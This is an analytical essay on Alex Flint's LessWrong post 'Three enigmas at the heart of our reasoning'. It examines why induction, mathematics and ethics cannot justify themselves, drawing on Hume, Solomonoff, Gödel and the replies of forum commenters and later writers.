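# Alex Flint's "Three enigmas at the heart of our reasoning"

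## What does the essay ask, and why did Flint write it?

Alex Flint's *Three enigmas at the heart of our reasoning* (2021) asks what exactly people rely on when they trust three kinds of reasoning: empiricism (Flint's term for reasoning about the physical world from observation), mathematical reasoning, and ethical reasoning. Flint holds that none of the three can justify itself, but that people are right to rely on all of them anyway. The short philosophical essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Its last part discusses a year Flint spent in a monastery and the kind of community in which he thinks people could face the essay's question.

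Flint works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their makers or humanity would want on reflection. When he first introduced himself on LessWrong, he was studying computer vision at Oxford. He had listened to a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then found the forum through the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. He already wanted to discuss how the practical tools of AI related to the forum's more abstract models of rationality. By June 2020, when he posted *The ground of optimization* on LessWrong, he was writing about the theory of intelligent systems in general.

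The essay opens by disclosing that it is independent research funded by a grant and that it is based on "reflections from personal experience". The second disclosure is unusual for an argument about the foundations of mathematics. It matters later because some of Flint's claims have little support beyond personal experience, though others can be assessed without it.

Flint does not name the funder. It may have been the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on humanity's long-run prospects. In *July 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues list an $80,000 grant to Flint for research into optimization, knowledge and agency. But the payout date is 2 October 2021, when Flint had already been working independently for about a year, so the money behind the essay may well have come from elsewhere. Flint told the fund that he wanted to identify the frames AI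 researchers use without knowing it, so that they could choose whether to keep them. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the application, thought Flint's work was among the best that independent researchers had produced. The essay attempts something similar for human reasoning as a whole, though Flint does not draw the connection himself.

Flint gave a plainer motive in the discussion under the essay. He wants his actions to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. That requires reasoning, so he cares which parts of his reasoning deserve trust. He added that he had been unable to commit fully to his work until he had spent substantial time on this question.

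### The question

Flint's central question is: "What can we ultimately trust as a foundation for our reasoning?" He doesn't offer a foundation himself. He tells readers not to take radical scepticism seriously, the position that we have no good reason to trust even our basic ways of forming beliefs, but he wants them to examine "why it need not be taken seriously".

Flint keeps our trust fixed and treats its missing foundation as the thing to explain, whereas a sceptic concludes from the missing foundation that we should withdraw our trust. If a bridge had carried traffic for centuries but no engineer could work out what held it up, it would be silly to close it or to pretend that somebody had found the answer. Flint asks readers to doubt only that they know where their confidence comes from. He says repeatedly that he isn't asking them to doubt that what worked before will work again, to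 stop doing mathematics, or to doubt ethics.

He also asks a practical question, the one he calls enormously important: "how can we go about our work without being hindered by self-doubt?" By self-doubt he means doubt about the methods of reasoning a person has built their life on, not low confidence in their own talents.

Flint moves between the two questions as if an answer to one would also answer the other, which isn't obvious. A flawless reply to the sceptic could leave a worried reader just as worried, and the worry might go away without any reply, for example after a long holiday. Much of the difficulty in judging the essay comes from the way Flint links the two questions.

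### The argument in order

Set out as separate claims, the argument goes like this:

1. Most people trust empirical, mathematical and ethical reasoning a good deal and run their lives on it.
2. None of the three supplies its own foundation. Someone who asks "why should I believe it?" about its basic principles ends up back at those principles, or at one of the other two kinds of reasoning, where the same question starts again.
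3. People act on all three anyway, and it mostly goes well. Houses stand up and power plants produce electricity.
4. So whatever makes this trust reasonable does not lie inside the three systems, and we have no account of what it is.
5. The unexplained trust leaves a doubt that runs in people's minds all the time and hinders their work.
6. People can work through the doubt if they have protected time and the right company, which Flint found in a monastery.

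Flint claims that no system supplies its own foundation and concludes that the source of trust lies elsewhere. These are philosophical claims, which a reader can check by thinking about them. He also claims that people trust these methods, that a doubt about them persists, and that the doubt damages their work. These are psychological claims and would need evidence about people. Flint readily accepts the empirical observation that acting on the three kinds of reasoning goes well, but he points out that it cannot serve as the foundation because it relies on the kind of reasoning in question.

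Flint's philosophical conclusion is only that the reason for trusting empiricism does not lie within empiricism; he does not claim that empiricism is untrustworthy. He insists that he means this literally and nothing deeper. A reader asked why people should not just accept that nothing has an ultimate justification and carry on with their lives. Flint agreed that no system of reasoning seems able to provide its own ultimate justification. But he thought that whether anything at all can be ultimately justified was a separate question, still open and worth setting time aside for.

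That reply leaves open whether something outside the three systems justifies our trust in them, or whether the trust needs no such justification and it was a mistake to expect one. Flint notices the second possibility when he writes that practical problem-solving does not seem to need an ultimate justification and asks why, but he does not choose between the two.

### Regress, circle and criterion

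A justification is a reason that supports a belief or a method of reasoning. Philosophers have long known that demands for justification can go wrong in several ways, and Flint's essay combines three of them.

The regress of reasons is the chain you get by asking why anyone should believe each reason. Suppose a traveller believes her train leaves at nine because the timetable lists that time. Asked why she trusts the timetable, she answers that it has been right all year. She can then be asked why past trains are evidence about this morning's. In ordinary life, people are satisfied once they reach something they both accept, so the regress appears only when someone keeps asking.

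Such a chain can go in only three ways. It can stop, so that the whole chain rests on a belief that nothing supports, it can return to an earlier belief and form a circle, or it can continue forever. Abram Demski, commenting under Gordon Worley's *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021), wrote that people feel that every belief should have a justification, that circles should not count, and that endless chains should not count, but that no mathematical structure satisfies all three demands. Demski concludes that the demands are naive. A reader put much the same trilemma to Flint, who conceded that nobody can consistently hold all three but did not say which he would give up.

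Circular justification is support for a claim or method that already relies on that claim or method. Suppose a man lends money to a stranger and, when asked how he knows the stranger is honest, says the stranger told him so. The stranger's word is good evidence only if he is honest, which is what was in doubt. The reply contains nothing false or inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the stranger is honest, because a swindler would also have claimed to be.

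The third difficulty, the problem of the criterion, is about where to begin. We need a standard to recognise knowledge, but we must already recognise some knowledge to choose one. For example, someone who wants to pick edible mushrooms needs a good field guide, but to tell whether a guide is good, she has to check it against mushrooms she already knows to be edible. If she has neither a guide she trusts nor a mushroom she is sure of, she cannot start. Real foragers avoid this problem because someone else has already done the sorting for them. We can't rely on others in this way for the basic methods of reasoning, because they face the same problem.

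Worley has raised this last problem on LessWrong for years, and commented under Flint's essay that all three enigmas are instances of it. Flint fully agreed. He said he had meant to link to Worley's post from the start but had lost the link while moving paragraphs around. The link is now at the end of the essay.

That agreement settles less than it appears to if Demski is right about the label "the problem of the criterion". In an example from Worley's post, someone measures a thing as three inches long with a ruler, then has to say how they know the ruler is accurate, and then how they know that. This looks like the regress of reasons. Demski complains that the label has come to cover at least four problems: how to answer a sceptic, how to avoid circles and endless chains, how creatures like us in fact come to know things, and how we ought to manage our beliefs. He says people who have solved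 one of these then think they have solved the rest. Worley replied that he had partly confused the problem of the criterion with his broader idea that uncertainty is fundamental to all knowledge.

The distinction matters for Flint because an answer to one difficulty can leave another unresolved. If we stop the regress by accepting some beliefs without a reason, we still have to decide which beliefs to accept this way and on what grounds, which is the problem of the criterion again. Flint's repeated "why should I believe it?" is a regress, while his question about what can be trusted is closer to the problem of the criterion. LessWrong's *The Problem of the Criterion*, a page Worley edited, lists where people usually look for a solution: the self-consistency of their beliefs, assumptions they accept without grounds, and the purposes they want knowledge to serve. Flint adopts none of these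 in the essay.

### From a gap in the argument to a doubt in the mind

Flint suggests that lacking an explanation leads to a doubt that hinders work, though he qualifies this with "I suspect". It doesn't follow from the points so far, since many things lack an explanation without troubling anyone.

Flint best explained how unexamined doubt harms our work in reply to a reader who had defended doubt as useful. In his example, an engineer designs the cars that will climb a space elevator but privately wonders whether the science behind the cable is sound. She can still do her job well. But if she cares about the result, Flint thinks the unexamined worry will slowly drain her motivation, and that spending a little time checking the science would help her design better cars. He believes everyone's work depends on reasoning in the way hers depends on the cable.

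The comparison makes the psychology believable, but it lends less support to the remedy. The engineer can read the tensile tests and be reassured or alarmed. By Flint's own argument, no test from within empiricism, mathematics or ethics could similarly reassure or alarm us about the foundations of reasoning. If examining those foundations helps, it must do so without supplying the missing proof.

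Two of the essay's claims are also hard to reconcile. Flint writes that people who question the foundations and find nothing continue their work "unabated", and soon afterwards that the doubt hinders their work. Both could be true if the doubt hinders them in a hidden way. This seems to be his view, since he describes people getting up from the armchair and doing the job, but with "incomplete confidence". A hidden effect is hard to check, however. One reader replied that such questions were interesting, but were not on the reader's mind and probably had little practical importance. Flint could say that the reader had grown used to the doubt, since he writes elsewhere in the essay that people get used to being haunted. But then no report of an untroubled mind could count against his claim. It seems safer to take the claim as true of Flint and of some people like him. The essay contains no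 evidence beyond his own case of how many such people there are.

### Flint's later review

Flint later wrote a short review of the essay, as he did for several of his older posts. In *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*, the review appears just after his remarks on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which dates it to late 2022 or later. He then tested whether ChatGPT could guide him through a kitchen task and answered technical questions about a theory of logical uncertainty. His comments as of April 2025 begin with one about a course announcement, and his profile at that date still described him as an independent AI alignment researcher.

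In the review, Flint calls the piece "an essay about methodology". He writes that the three impasses are certainly real and that philosophers have discussed each of them for hundreds of years. The essay is his plea to take them seriously by a method that does not drive a person insane and that clears the way for the real work of their life. He also says he cried a lot while writing it because the impasses matter so much to him.

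This description is fairer than the title suggests. It also makes the few paragraphs about what to do more important than the arguments that fill most of the essay. Flint proposes testing that advice by spending some time working with a "highly realized spiritual teacher". Someone who tried this could learn whether the doubt troubles them less, but not whether empiricism can be justified empirically. If the doubt persisted, they would have no way of knowing whether the method or the teacher had failed.

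## Why can these three kinds of reasoning not justify themselves?

Flint claims that nobody can justify empiricism by empirical means. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued for this in 1739, and Flint agreed with a reader that his first enigma is close or identical to Hume's problem of induction. Induction is reasoning from what we have observed to what we have not. Flint makes similar claims about mathematics and ethics, but with different arguments, which don't all succeed equally well.

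### Hume's dilemma and Flint's circle

Hume's example is a person who expects the next loaf of bread to nourish them because every loaf they have eaten has done so. In the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, this expectation depends on a uniformity principle, that cases we haven't observed resemble the ones we have. Hume allowed only two ways to argue for that principle. A demonstrative argument, such as a proof in geometry, establishes only things whose denial is a contradiction. The next loaf could be poisonous without contradiction, so a demonstrative argument can't establish the principle. A probable argument starts from experience, but past experience is a guide to the next loaf only if the uniformity principle already holds, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove.

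Hume thought that habit leads us to expect bread to nourish us, and that habit may serve us better here than slow and fallible reasoning would. He did not advise people to stop relying on that expectation.

Flint's version of the problem of induction, in *Three enigmas at the heart of our reasoning*, involves several principles where Hume's involves one: simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, the world runs on laws that don't suddenly change, and methods that worked before will work again. If someone asks why past methods should keep working, we can answer that it would be strange for the laws of nature to change just as we rely on them. If they then ask why we should disbelieve strange hypotheses, we can answer that simple ones have done better so far, but this assumes that what worked before will work again, which is what we were trying to justify.

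Some philosophers deny that all inductions share a principle. The future resembles the past only in some respects. For example, someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far shouldn't expect to be under 40 on every future birthday. On this view, each induction rests on its own specific assumption about the world, which a further induction must support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would turn Hume's circle into a regress. Flint's conclusion still holds, because an endless chain of empirical assumptions doesn't give empiricism an empirical foundation either.

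### Ten blue balls

A reader objected that induction does not start from Flint's principle about past success. Someone who draws ten balls at random from an urn and finds them all blue will expect the next to be blue. On this view, "what worked before will work again" is another pattern that we extend in the same way. The reader put the probability of another blue ball at around 95% but wasn't sure of the theoretical figure, which depends on the prior, the probabilities a person assigns before seeing any evidence.

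Suppose every ball is blue or red and goes back into the urn after each draw. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every proportion of blue balls is equally likely before the first draw. Averaged over all those proportions, the chance of ten blues in a row is 1/11 and the chance of eleven is 1/12. After ten blues, the chance that the next ball is blue is therefore 1/12 divided by 1/11, which is 11/12, or about 92%.

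Now suppose that every sequence of colours is equally likely beforehand. There are 2,048 possible sequences of eleven draws. Only two begin with ten blues, one ending in blue and the other in red. The probability that the next draw is blue is therefore 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 after a million blues.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, points out that Laplace's prior has a problem too. It assigns zero probability to the hypothesis that all the balls are blue, so no number of draws can confirm it. If we give that hypothesis half the prior probability and spread the rest evenly, the probability that the next ball is blue after ten blues is 143/144, over 99%. The reader's guess lies between this and Laplace's figure.

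All three priors obey the laws of probability, and we apply them to the same ten draws, so we can't choose between them from the draws alone. The prior that never learns assumes in advance that the draws have nothing to do with each other. We know from experience of urns that this would be a silly assumption for a real urn, but Hume's question is why we may also reject it for nature as a whole.

Flint answered the reader by imagining someone who holds the opposite rule, that things that have never worked will tend to work in future. Asked why, this person says the rule has never worked, so it will work now. They can reach that conclusion only by assuming the rule, and Flint thinks the defender of induction also assumes the rule they are defending.

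Philosophers call such a rule counterinduction, and some accept the parallel without much worry. David Papineau, for example, thinks an inductive argument for induction is meant only to check that our beliefs fit together, not to persuade a sceptic. This check has some value because a rule can fail it. The rule "believe whatever the newspaper prints" fails if the newspaper prints that it is unreliable. But induction and counterinduction both pass, so passing can't be our reason for preferring induction.

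### Solomonoff's universal prior

We might try to resolve the difficulty of choosing a prior by finding one that suits every problem. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964. We write all observations as a string of 0s and 1s, then feed random coin flips as a program into a universal computer, which can run any program. The prior probability of a string is the chance that the computer's output begins with it. The coin flips produce a particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so strings that short programs can produce get most of the probability.

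The prior that never learned from the urn treated the outcomes themselves as coin flips. Solomonoff instead uses coin flips to write programs, which then produce the outcomes. Hutter argues that this intermediate step lets the universal prior learn.

Solomonoff also proved a bound on the universal prior's total prediction error. Let μ be the true probabilities that generate the observations, and let K(μ), their Kolmogorov complexity, be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes them. The squared error of each prediction is the squared difference between the probability the universal prior assigns to the next bit and the true probability. Over an endless sequence of predictions, the expected sum of these squared errors is at most (ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

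The proof, in outline, starts with the universal prior, which contains μ as one hypothesis with a weight of roughly 2 to the power −K(μ). The prior therefore gives any string at least that fraction of the string's true probability. Taking logarithms of this bound shows that the prior's total expected disadvantage against someone who knows μ is at most K(μ) ln 2, however long the sequence lasts. Each prediction adds at least twice its squared error to that disadvantage, so the squared errors add up to at most half of it.

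For an environment with a 100-bit description, the bound is about 35. On average, fewer than 140 predictions could ever be wrong by 0.5 or more. The theorems in Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* include an added constant, so these figures hold only up to a constant that depends on the computer.

One assumption is that the environment is computable, meaning that some program could calculate its probabilities. Flint asks why we should believe this of the real world, and reports the physicist David Deutsch's answer that computability is an observed property of physics. Deutsch thinks that computability, like the conservation of energy, deserves more confidence than any particular law. Flint replies that inferring a property of the world from observations is empiricism again. He is right that Deutsch's answer can't serve as a foundation, though it may still be a good argument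 for anyone who already accepts induction.

Flint overstates what depends on the assumption when he writes that the universal prior predicts about as well as any other method only if the world is computable. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that a mixture of all computable predictors does at most a fixed amount worse than each of them on every sequence, computable or not, under a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens. A computable world is needed for the finite total error, but not for the mixture to predict about as well as any computable method.

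The other assumption is the choice of computer. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two universal machines. One uses an ordinary programming language, in which a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. The other uses a language designed to make the second program shorter, so someone who uses that machine should expect a one after ten zeros. Hutter admits that predictions from short strings can be arbitrary, and suggests first supplying the machine with all our scientific knowledge. This helps with reasonable machines, but however much data we supply, somebody could build a machine with a very short program that prints exactly those data and then something we wouldn't expect.

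Solomonoff's defenders reply that predictions from different machines converge as the data grow. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that the choice of machine matters little if people agree on a common one and supply interpreters for their preferred languages. Agreement would settle disputes between them, but it wouldn't justify their choice, because they could also agree on one of Neth's odd machines.

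The universal prior also can't be computed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method learns every computable pattern. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence. Computable approximations to the universal prior exist, but Neth shows that they don't always converge with one another, so anyone who uses them can't rely on the reply about convergence.

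### Must simple hypotheses be more probable?

Another reader thought that logic alone supports a preference for simplicity. They reasoned that for any level of complexity, finitely many hypotheses are simpler and infinitely many are more complex, so any probability distribution must favour simpler hypotheses.

Part of this is correct. The probabilities of competing hypotheses must add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more. Any other threshold above zero also allows only a finite number, so probabilities must shrink towards zero along an infinite list of hypotheses ordered from simple to complex.

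But the probabilities needn't shrink in order. Suppose we give the first hypothesis a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, then swap the probabilities of the first and the thousandth. The total is still 1, but the thousandth hypothesis is now the most probable. We could make a similar swap between "every ball is blue" and "the first ten draws are blue and the rest are red". Both hypotheses fit the ten draws perfectly, so the swap reverses their ranking and can change what we expect next. The reader's argument restricts the far end of the list, but it doesn't help scientists compare two particular hypotheses, which is what they usually need to do.

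### How far the first enigma goes

Taken literally, Flint's claim holds. Every empirical argument for induction that he or his readers consider relies on induction at some step, and the most impressive theorem in the area assumes a prior that doesn't come from observation.

This does not rule out reasons from outside empiricism. Hans Reichenbach compared induction to an operation that a doctor can't promise will save a patient, but that is the only thing that could. Gerhard Schurz makes the argument more precise with a method that weights the predictions of other methods by their track records. He proves that in the long run it does as well as the best of any finite number of available methods. People can use it, unlike Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg has objected that this justifies following Schurz's method but not always using induction, because Schurz's method might one day abandon ordinary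 induction. Schurz also can't promise that any available method will do well. Still, his theorem gives us a reason to watch track records without first assuming that the future will resemble the past, though we can trust that reason only as much as we trust mathematics.

### The second enigma: mathematics

Flint describes mathematics as a set of starting axioms and a logic that generates new sentences from old ones. He asks why we believe this foundation is sturdy. He writes that mathematicians once hoped to find a foundation that could prove its own sturdiness, until Kurt Gödel showed that this is impossible.

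Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, has conditions that Flint leaves out. It applies to a formal theory if a computer could list the axioms and the theory contains enough arithmetic to represent facts about its own proofs as facts about numbers. If such a theory is consistent, meaning that it doesn't prove both a sentence and its negation, it cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. "Never" is a little too strong, because the logician Dan Willard constructed weak arithmetics that do prove their own consistency, although they can't prove that multiplying two numbers always gives an answer.

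A theory's proof of its own consistency wouldn't reassure us much anyway, because an inconsistent theory of this strength can always prove the same thing. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a theory proves both A and not-A. From A we can infer "A or B", whatever B is, and since we also have not-A, we can infer B. If B is the sentence that the theory is consistent, then the theory has proved its own consistency. Flint makes the same point informally when he asks why anyone before Gödel would have believed a theory that asserted its own soundness.

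Gödel did more damage to David Hilbert's hope of proving powerful mathematics consistent using only modest methods that hardly anybody doubted. Such a proof would have been really reassuring, but if a theory can't prove its own consistency with all its resources, it can't do so with a modest part of them.

Gerhard Gentzen nevertheless proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic in 1936. He assigned each proof a position in an infinite ordering and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a lower position. Repeating this would give an endless descent, so if no endless descent exists, no contradiction does. Ordinary arithmetic cannot prove the principle that rules out endless descents in this ordering, which is called transfinite induction up to the ordinal ε₀. Gentzen needed little else, so his proof may well convince someone who finds the principle clearer than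 arithmetic as a whole, but it gives anyone who doubts the principle no reason to accept it.

Flint's reference to the "nine axioms of Peano Arithmetic" is also a slip. Giuseppe Peano's 1889 list had nine axioms, including a single axiom of mathematical induction that covers every property of numbers. Flint pairs the nine with first-order logic, which can't express such an axiom. First-order Peano arithmetic instead has a separate induction axiom for each formula. There are infinitely many of these, and no finite list could replace them. The slip is harmless because a computer can still list all the axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies.

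The same question applies to logic as to the axioms. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts p and accepts that p implies q, but refuses to conclude q. Achilles adds a further premise, that if both of these are true then q is true. The tortoise accepts this too, but still won't conclude q. More premises don't help, because the tortoise is unwilling to use a rule of inference, and no argument can persuade someone who won't use any.

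One reader suggested how mathematicians could partly avoid this problem. A mathematical statement can be true because it follows from the axioms or because it describes something in the world. Adding whole numbers works for both cups and gallons of petrol, but adding halves works only for the petrol, since two halves of a broken cup don't make a cup. A mathematician can limit her claim to the first sense, that the theorem follows from the axioms, and rely on experience to learn which things behave like numbers. She then has less to defend, but she still relies on logic and needs the axioms to be consistent, since every sentence follows from inconsistent axioms.

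No proof of consistency will persuade someone who doubts everything the proof uses, so the second enigma holds too. This is less worrying than it sounds, because much of our confidence in mathematics never came from its foundations. In 1902 Bertrand Russell told Gottlob Frege that he had found a contradiction in the system on which Frege hoped to base arithmetic. Nobody concluded that two and two might not be four. Mathematicians looked for better axioms, and they would have rejected any that gave the wrong sums. This supports Flint's view that our trust rests on something other than the formal system, and it suggests that some of our trust in mathematics rests on simple results we are surer of than any axiom.

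### The third enigma: ethics

Flint says the least about ethics. He names three families of ethical theory. According to virtue ethics, we should cultivate good character; according to deontology, we should follow our duties; and according to consequentialism, we should choose actions by their results. He then considers two ways to order ethics relative to the other kinds of reasoning.

We could start from the claim that we should serve the welfare of sentient beings, then use observation and logic to work out how. But the starting claim would still need support, and Hume gives a reason to think that facts won't provide it. He noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. For example, to get from the fact that punching a man would hurt him to the conclusion that you shouldn't punch him, you also need a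 premise such as "hurting people is wrong". The rule that you can't derive an "ought" from facts alone needs careful wording, because "grass is green" validly implies "grass is green or you ought to pay your debts", although this inference gives nobody a reason to pay their debts.

We could instead put ethics first and treat holding a belief as a moral act, justified by its consequences. Suppose an inspector asks whether she should believe that a bridge is safe. The consequences of believing it depend largely on whether the bridge will hold, and she needs ordinary empirical reasoning to find that out. This attempt to justify empiricism through ethics therefore already relies on empiricism.

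A reader proposed stopping the chain of questions at suffering, which is "just bad, period". This is a strong place to stop, because a person with a burned hand doesn't need an argument that the pain is bad, and any premise offered in support would be less certain than the claim itself. But Flint is wary of self-evidence in general. He told another reader that when something has struck him with the force of truth, the relief seemed to come from letting go of an old view, and he did not think the new one was self-evident.

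Even if we grant that suffering is bad, most of ethics remains open. Consequentialists and deontologists can both accept it and still disagree about whether to break a promise to spare someone pain. I also can't infer from my pain being bad that I must make sacrifices to relieve yours. People have found other claims self-evident too, such as that revenge is right, so we would need a way to tell which of these convictions to trust, which is the problem of the criterion again.

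The third enigma is therefore a sound objection to any attempt to derive ethics from facts alone. But Flint has not shown that every ethical claim needs support, and the claim that suffering is bad is a good candidate for one that doesn't.

Flint treats ethics as parallel to empirical and mathematical reasoning because we act every day "without all too much of a problem", but the parallel is weak. When engineers reason badly, the bridge falls down, and people who disagree about engineering can still agree that it fell. Ethics has no comparable test that everyone accepts. Slave owners would also have said that they acted every day without much of a problem. Flint can point to a record of success in empirical and mathematical reasoning and ask what explains it, but deciding what counts as success in ethics is itself an ethical question.

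## What should we do about doubts that no argument can end?

One of Flint's readers argued that the trouble applies to all reasoning, not only to empiricism, mathematics and ethics. Any chain of reasons must stop, repeat or go on forever. To prove this, we start with any belief and ask for a reason. If there is none, the chain stops. If there is one, we ask for a reason for that, and so on. If we never reach a belief without a reason, then either we return to an earlier belief, which makes a circle, or every step takes us to a new belief and the chain is endless. If a belief has several reasons, we can follow any of them and the argument still holds.

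The reader's own proof is slightly different and has a gap. It labels each belief with the length of the longest chain of reasons leading to it, but there is no longest chain if a belief has infinitely many reasons, with chains of one step, two steps, three steps and so on behind them. Following the reasons back one at a time avoids this problem.

Another reader objected that the argument works only for a finite number of beliefs. The argument doesn't need that assumption, but the number of beliefs affects whether a chain of reasons can be endless. Someone with 1,000 beliefs who starts at one and takes 1,000 steps back must visit some belief twice. Only someone who can keep producing new reasons could have an endless chain. The reader suggested that a finite mind could do this by following a rule, but then we could ask why anyone should trust the rule.

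Flint accepted the proof but pointed out that people hardly ever experience any of the three outcomes. His own exchange with the reader would end because they understood each other, ran out of energy or had other things to do. The reader agreed that most conversations stop at shared ground. If Alice asks Bob why a film character did something, they stop once Bob supplies the fact she missed, without questioning the rest of what they know about the film. But these endings aren't a fourth option, because the proof is about how reasons are arranged, not how people move among them.

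Another reader wondered whether it is a mistake to expect a reason for everything. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin thinks some mathematical facts are true for no reason, and he described an endless list of yes-or-no questions about whole numbers whose answers no algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. This helps less than it seems to, because if nothing simpler implies the answer to one of these questions, we just don't know the answer, and we aren't entitled to believe "yes" for no reason.

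Flint still leaves open whether anything can be ultimately justified. He compares the known impossibility arguments to the relativization barrier in computer science. That barrier rules out a large class of methods for settling whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, but it doesn't settle the question. I think the comparison makes his position look stronger than it is, because computer scientists know of proof methods that avoid the barrier, whereas no chain of reasons avoids the reader's proof. Flint would have to find that one of the three outcomes is acceptable, or find something to trust that isn't a reason.

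### Carrying on without a final reason

The reader who told Flint to accept the limit and get on with life added that wondering why your house hasn't fallen down won't make it fall. Another reader had made peace with the enigmas about ten years earlier by trying to doubt everything. They found it much harder to doubt their own senses than to doubt that an invisible pink unicorn exists, so their ordinary beliefs survived.

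But what we find hard to doubt depends partly on what we are used to. For most of history, people would have found it very hard to doubt that the earth stands still. We could also accept the limit and still not know which methods to keep. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), asks why we can't assume anything we like if we are allowed to end with an assumption we can't justify.

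Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose essays shaped LessWrong, answers that we should never stop examining our assumptions, but that we have to do so with the minds we already have. He treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question. He sees reason for suspicion because evolution shaped the brain for life on the savanna, not for mathematics. But he also has some confidence in it, since evolution would have quickly eliminated creatures that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before. He admits that this reasoning goes in a loop, since he relies on his brain to learn about evolution.

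He thinks such loops differ from ordinary circular arguments. A sheet of paper could have two sentences on it, "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams." If we could learn the mass of helium by believing the sheet, we could learn about the world without observing it. We can plausibly explain how eyes and brains come to be roughly right, but not how the sheet would. People also find errors through such loops. Yudkowsky points out that people who lose their religion notice, while still believing, that nobody answers their prayers, rather than first emptying their minds and starting again.

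Yudkowsky gives no test for telling a good loop from a bad one. He relies on common sense, and concedes that someone attached to a circular argument will call it a reflective loop. Abram Demski, who largely agrees with him, complains about the missing test in the discussion under Worley's post.

We could test a circular argument by asking whether it might have given the answer "no". The sheet of paper fails this test, because its claim to be true would read the same whatever helium weighs. Induction passes, because a long record of failures would count against it. Counterinduction also passes, because a long record of successes would count against it. In *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, the LessWrong commenter TAG argues that a circular deduction can prove anything, whereas a circular defence of induction at least starts from evidence. This is a good reason to reject the sheet of paper,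 but not counterinduction, which starts from the same evidence as induction.

Yudkowsky would not be very troubled by this. He doesn't expect any argument to persuade every possible mind, and says that none could persuade a rock. His method is good advice for people whose reasoning already works fairly well. One of Flint's readers described using it when their thinking was haphazard but still good enough to recognise that attaching probabilities to beliefs was an improvement. Flint worries about how we know that our own reasoning works well enough, and Yudkowsky can answer only by using that same reasoning.

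Another reader thought we need to justify a method only when we are choosing or redesigning one. A carpenter deciding whether to buy a new saw should compare saws, but doesn't have to decide whether to have hands. Demski makes a related point: people are already using some method, and they won't lose their knowledge just because they can't justify it. He thinks the danger is greater for an agent that can rewrite itself.

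This saves a lot of pointless worry, but we often learn that a method needs replacing only because somebody examined it before a replacement was available. Doctors who never asked whether bloodletting worked had no reason to look for anything better. Flint replied similarly to a reader who said that expecting the future to resemble the past is just how brains work. He thought that the deeper such a habit goes, the more it matters whether it helps us see clearly.

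### Worley's appeal to usefulness

Worley thinks we can't avoid unjustified assumptions, and that we choose them because they serve our purposes. That purpose should usually be to predict what we will observe. He worries, though, that people who accept this will use it as an excuse to stop asking questions. He wants them to remember that the problem has no solution, even while they act as if they had one.

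He developed the idea into a book, *Fundamental Uncertainty*, and announced in *Uncertain Updates May 2026* (2026) that it would come out in print and as an e-book on 15 May 2026. In *The Origin of Uncertainty*, he explains that what we care about comes from our evolved goals of survival and reproduction. No rule of probability determines the probabilities we start with, but evolution keeps them from being arbitrary, since an animal that learned nothing from experience would not have lived long.

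That explains why we have the assumptions we do, but not why we should expect them to stay useful. Inferring future usefulness from past usefulness would again rely on induction. I think this is the most serious problem with treating Worley's answer as a foundation, though he doesn't claim to have solved the problem of the criterion.

The book's reviewers mostly attack a bolder claim, that the truth we can know depends on what we care about. Stanislav Krym, in a review also called *Fundamental Uncertainty*, accepts that we make practical assumptions and know most about what we have put effort into studying, but he denies that this makes the truth depend on our concerns. TAG also wants to keep truth separate from usefulness. They seem right to me, since sailors choose which rocks to chart by what matters to them, without changing where the rocks are.

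*The Uncertainty That Matters Isn't Fundamental*, by a LessWrong writer called Jimmy, raises a different objection to Worley. If we can't be certain of our standards, we also can't be certain that any remaining uncertainty is permanent, so its supposed permanence never justifies giving up the search for an answer. For example, people may disagree about whether someone who returns a lost wallet should keep a fee. Jimmy suggests comparing towns with different customs and seeing which one people would rather live in. That wouldn't settle every moral dispute, since people may also disagree about what makes a town good, but it would settle more than they might expect.

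Worley gave this essay the $1,000 top prize in a contest about his book, as he announced in *Winners of the Fundamental Uncertainty Essay Contest*. He also conceded in a comment that fundamental uncertainty is rarely "load bearing" on any decision. This counts against Flint's claim, made to a reader, that if the foundations of reasoning aren't quite right, everything we build on them will be skewed. If Worley is right, doubt about foundations seldom gives us a reason to act differently. It could still harm our work by draining our motivation, and I find that part of Flint's claim more believable.

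### Flint's protected setting

Flint told one reader that he agreed with everything they had said about empiricism but that it didn't resolve the question. He wanted an account "that resolves doubt", and not merely an argument. So his own proposal is about the conditions in which a person could face the doubt. He reasons as follows:

1. To put the doubt to rest, a person has to work on a question such as what can really be trusted.
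2. Working on it takes sustained attention.
3. People have built up defences against such questions, and they can't give the question that attention without lowering them.
4. The defences are reasonable, because most of society won't look after someone in an ontological crisis, a period in which the picture of the world they have lived by stops making sense.
5. They therefore need a place that demonstrably will look after them.

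Flint found the monastery best able to do this. Its leaders had been through struggles of their own, so a student's crisis didn't easily unsettle them. He explains that students followed a rigid routine, practising the same simple day over and over, so that they could still get through it when nothing else made sense. He says meditation there was not about relaxation, and mentions howls of despair from the interview room.

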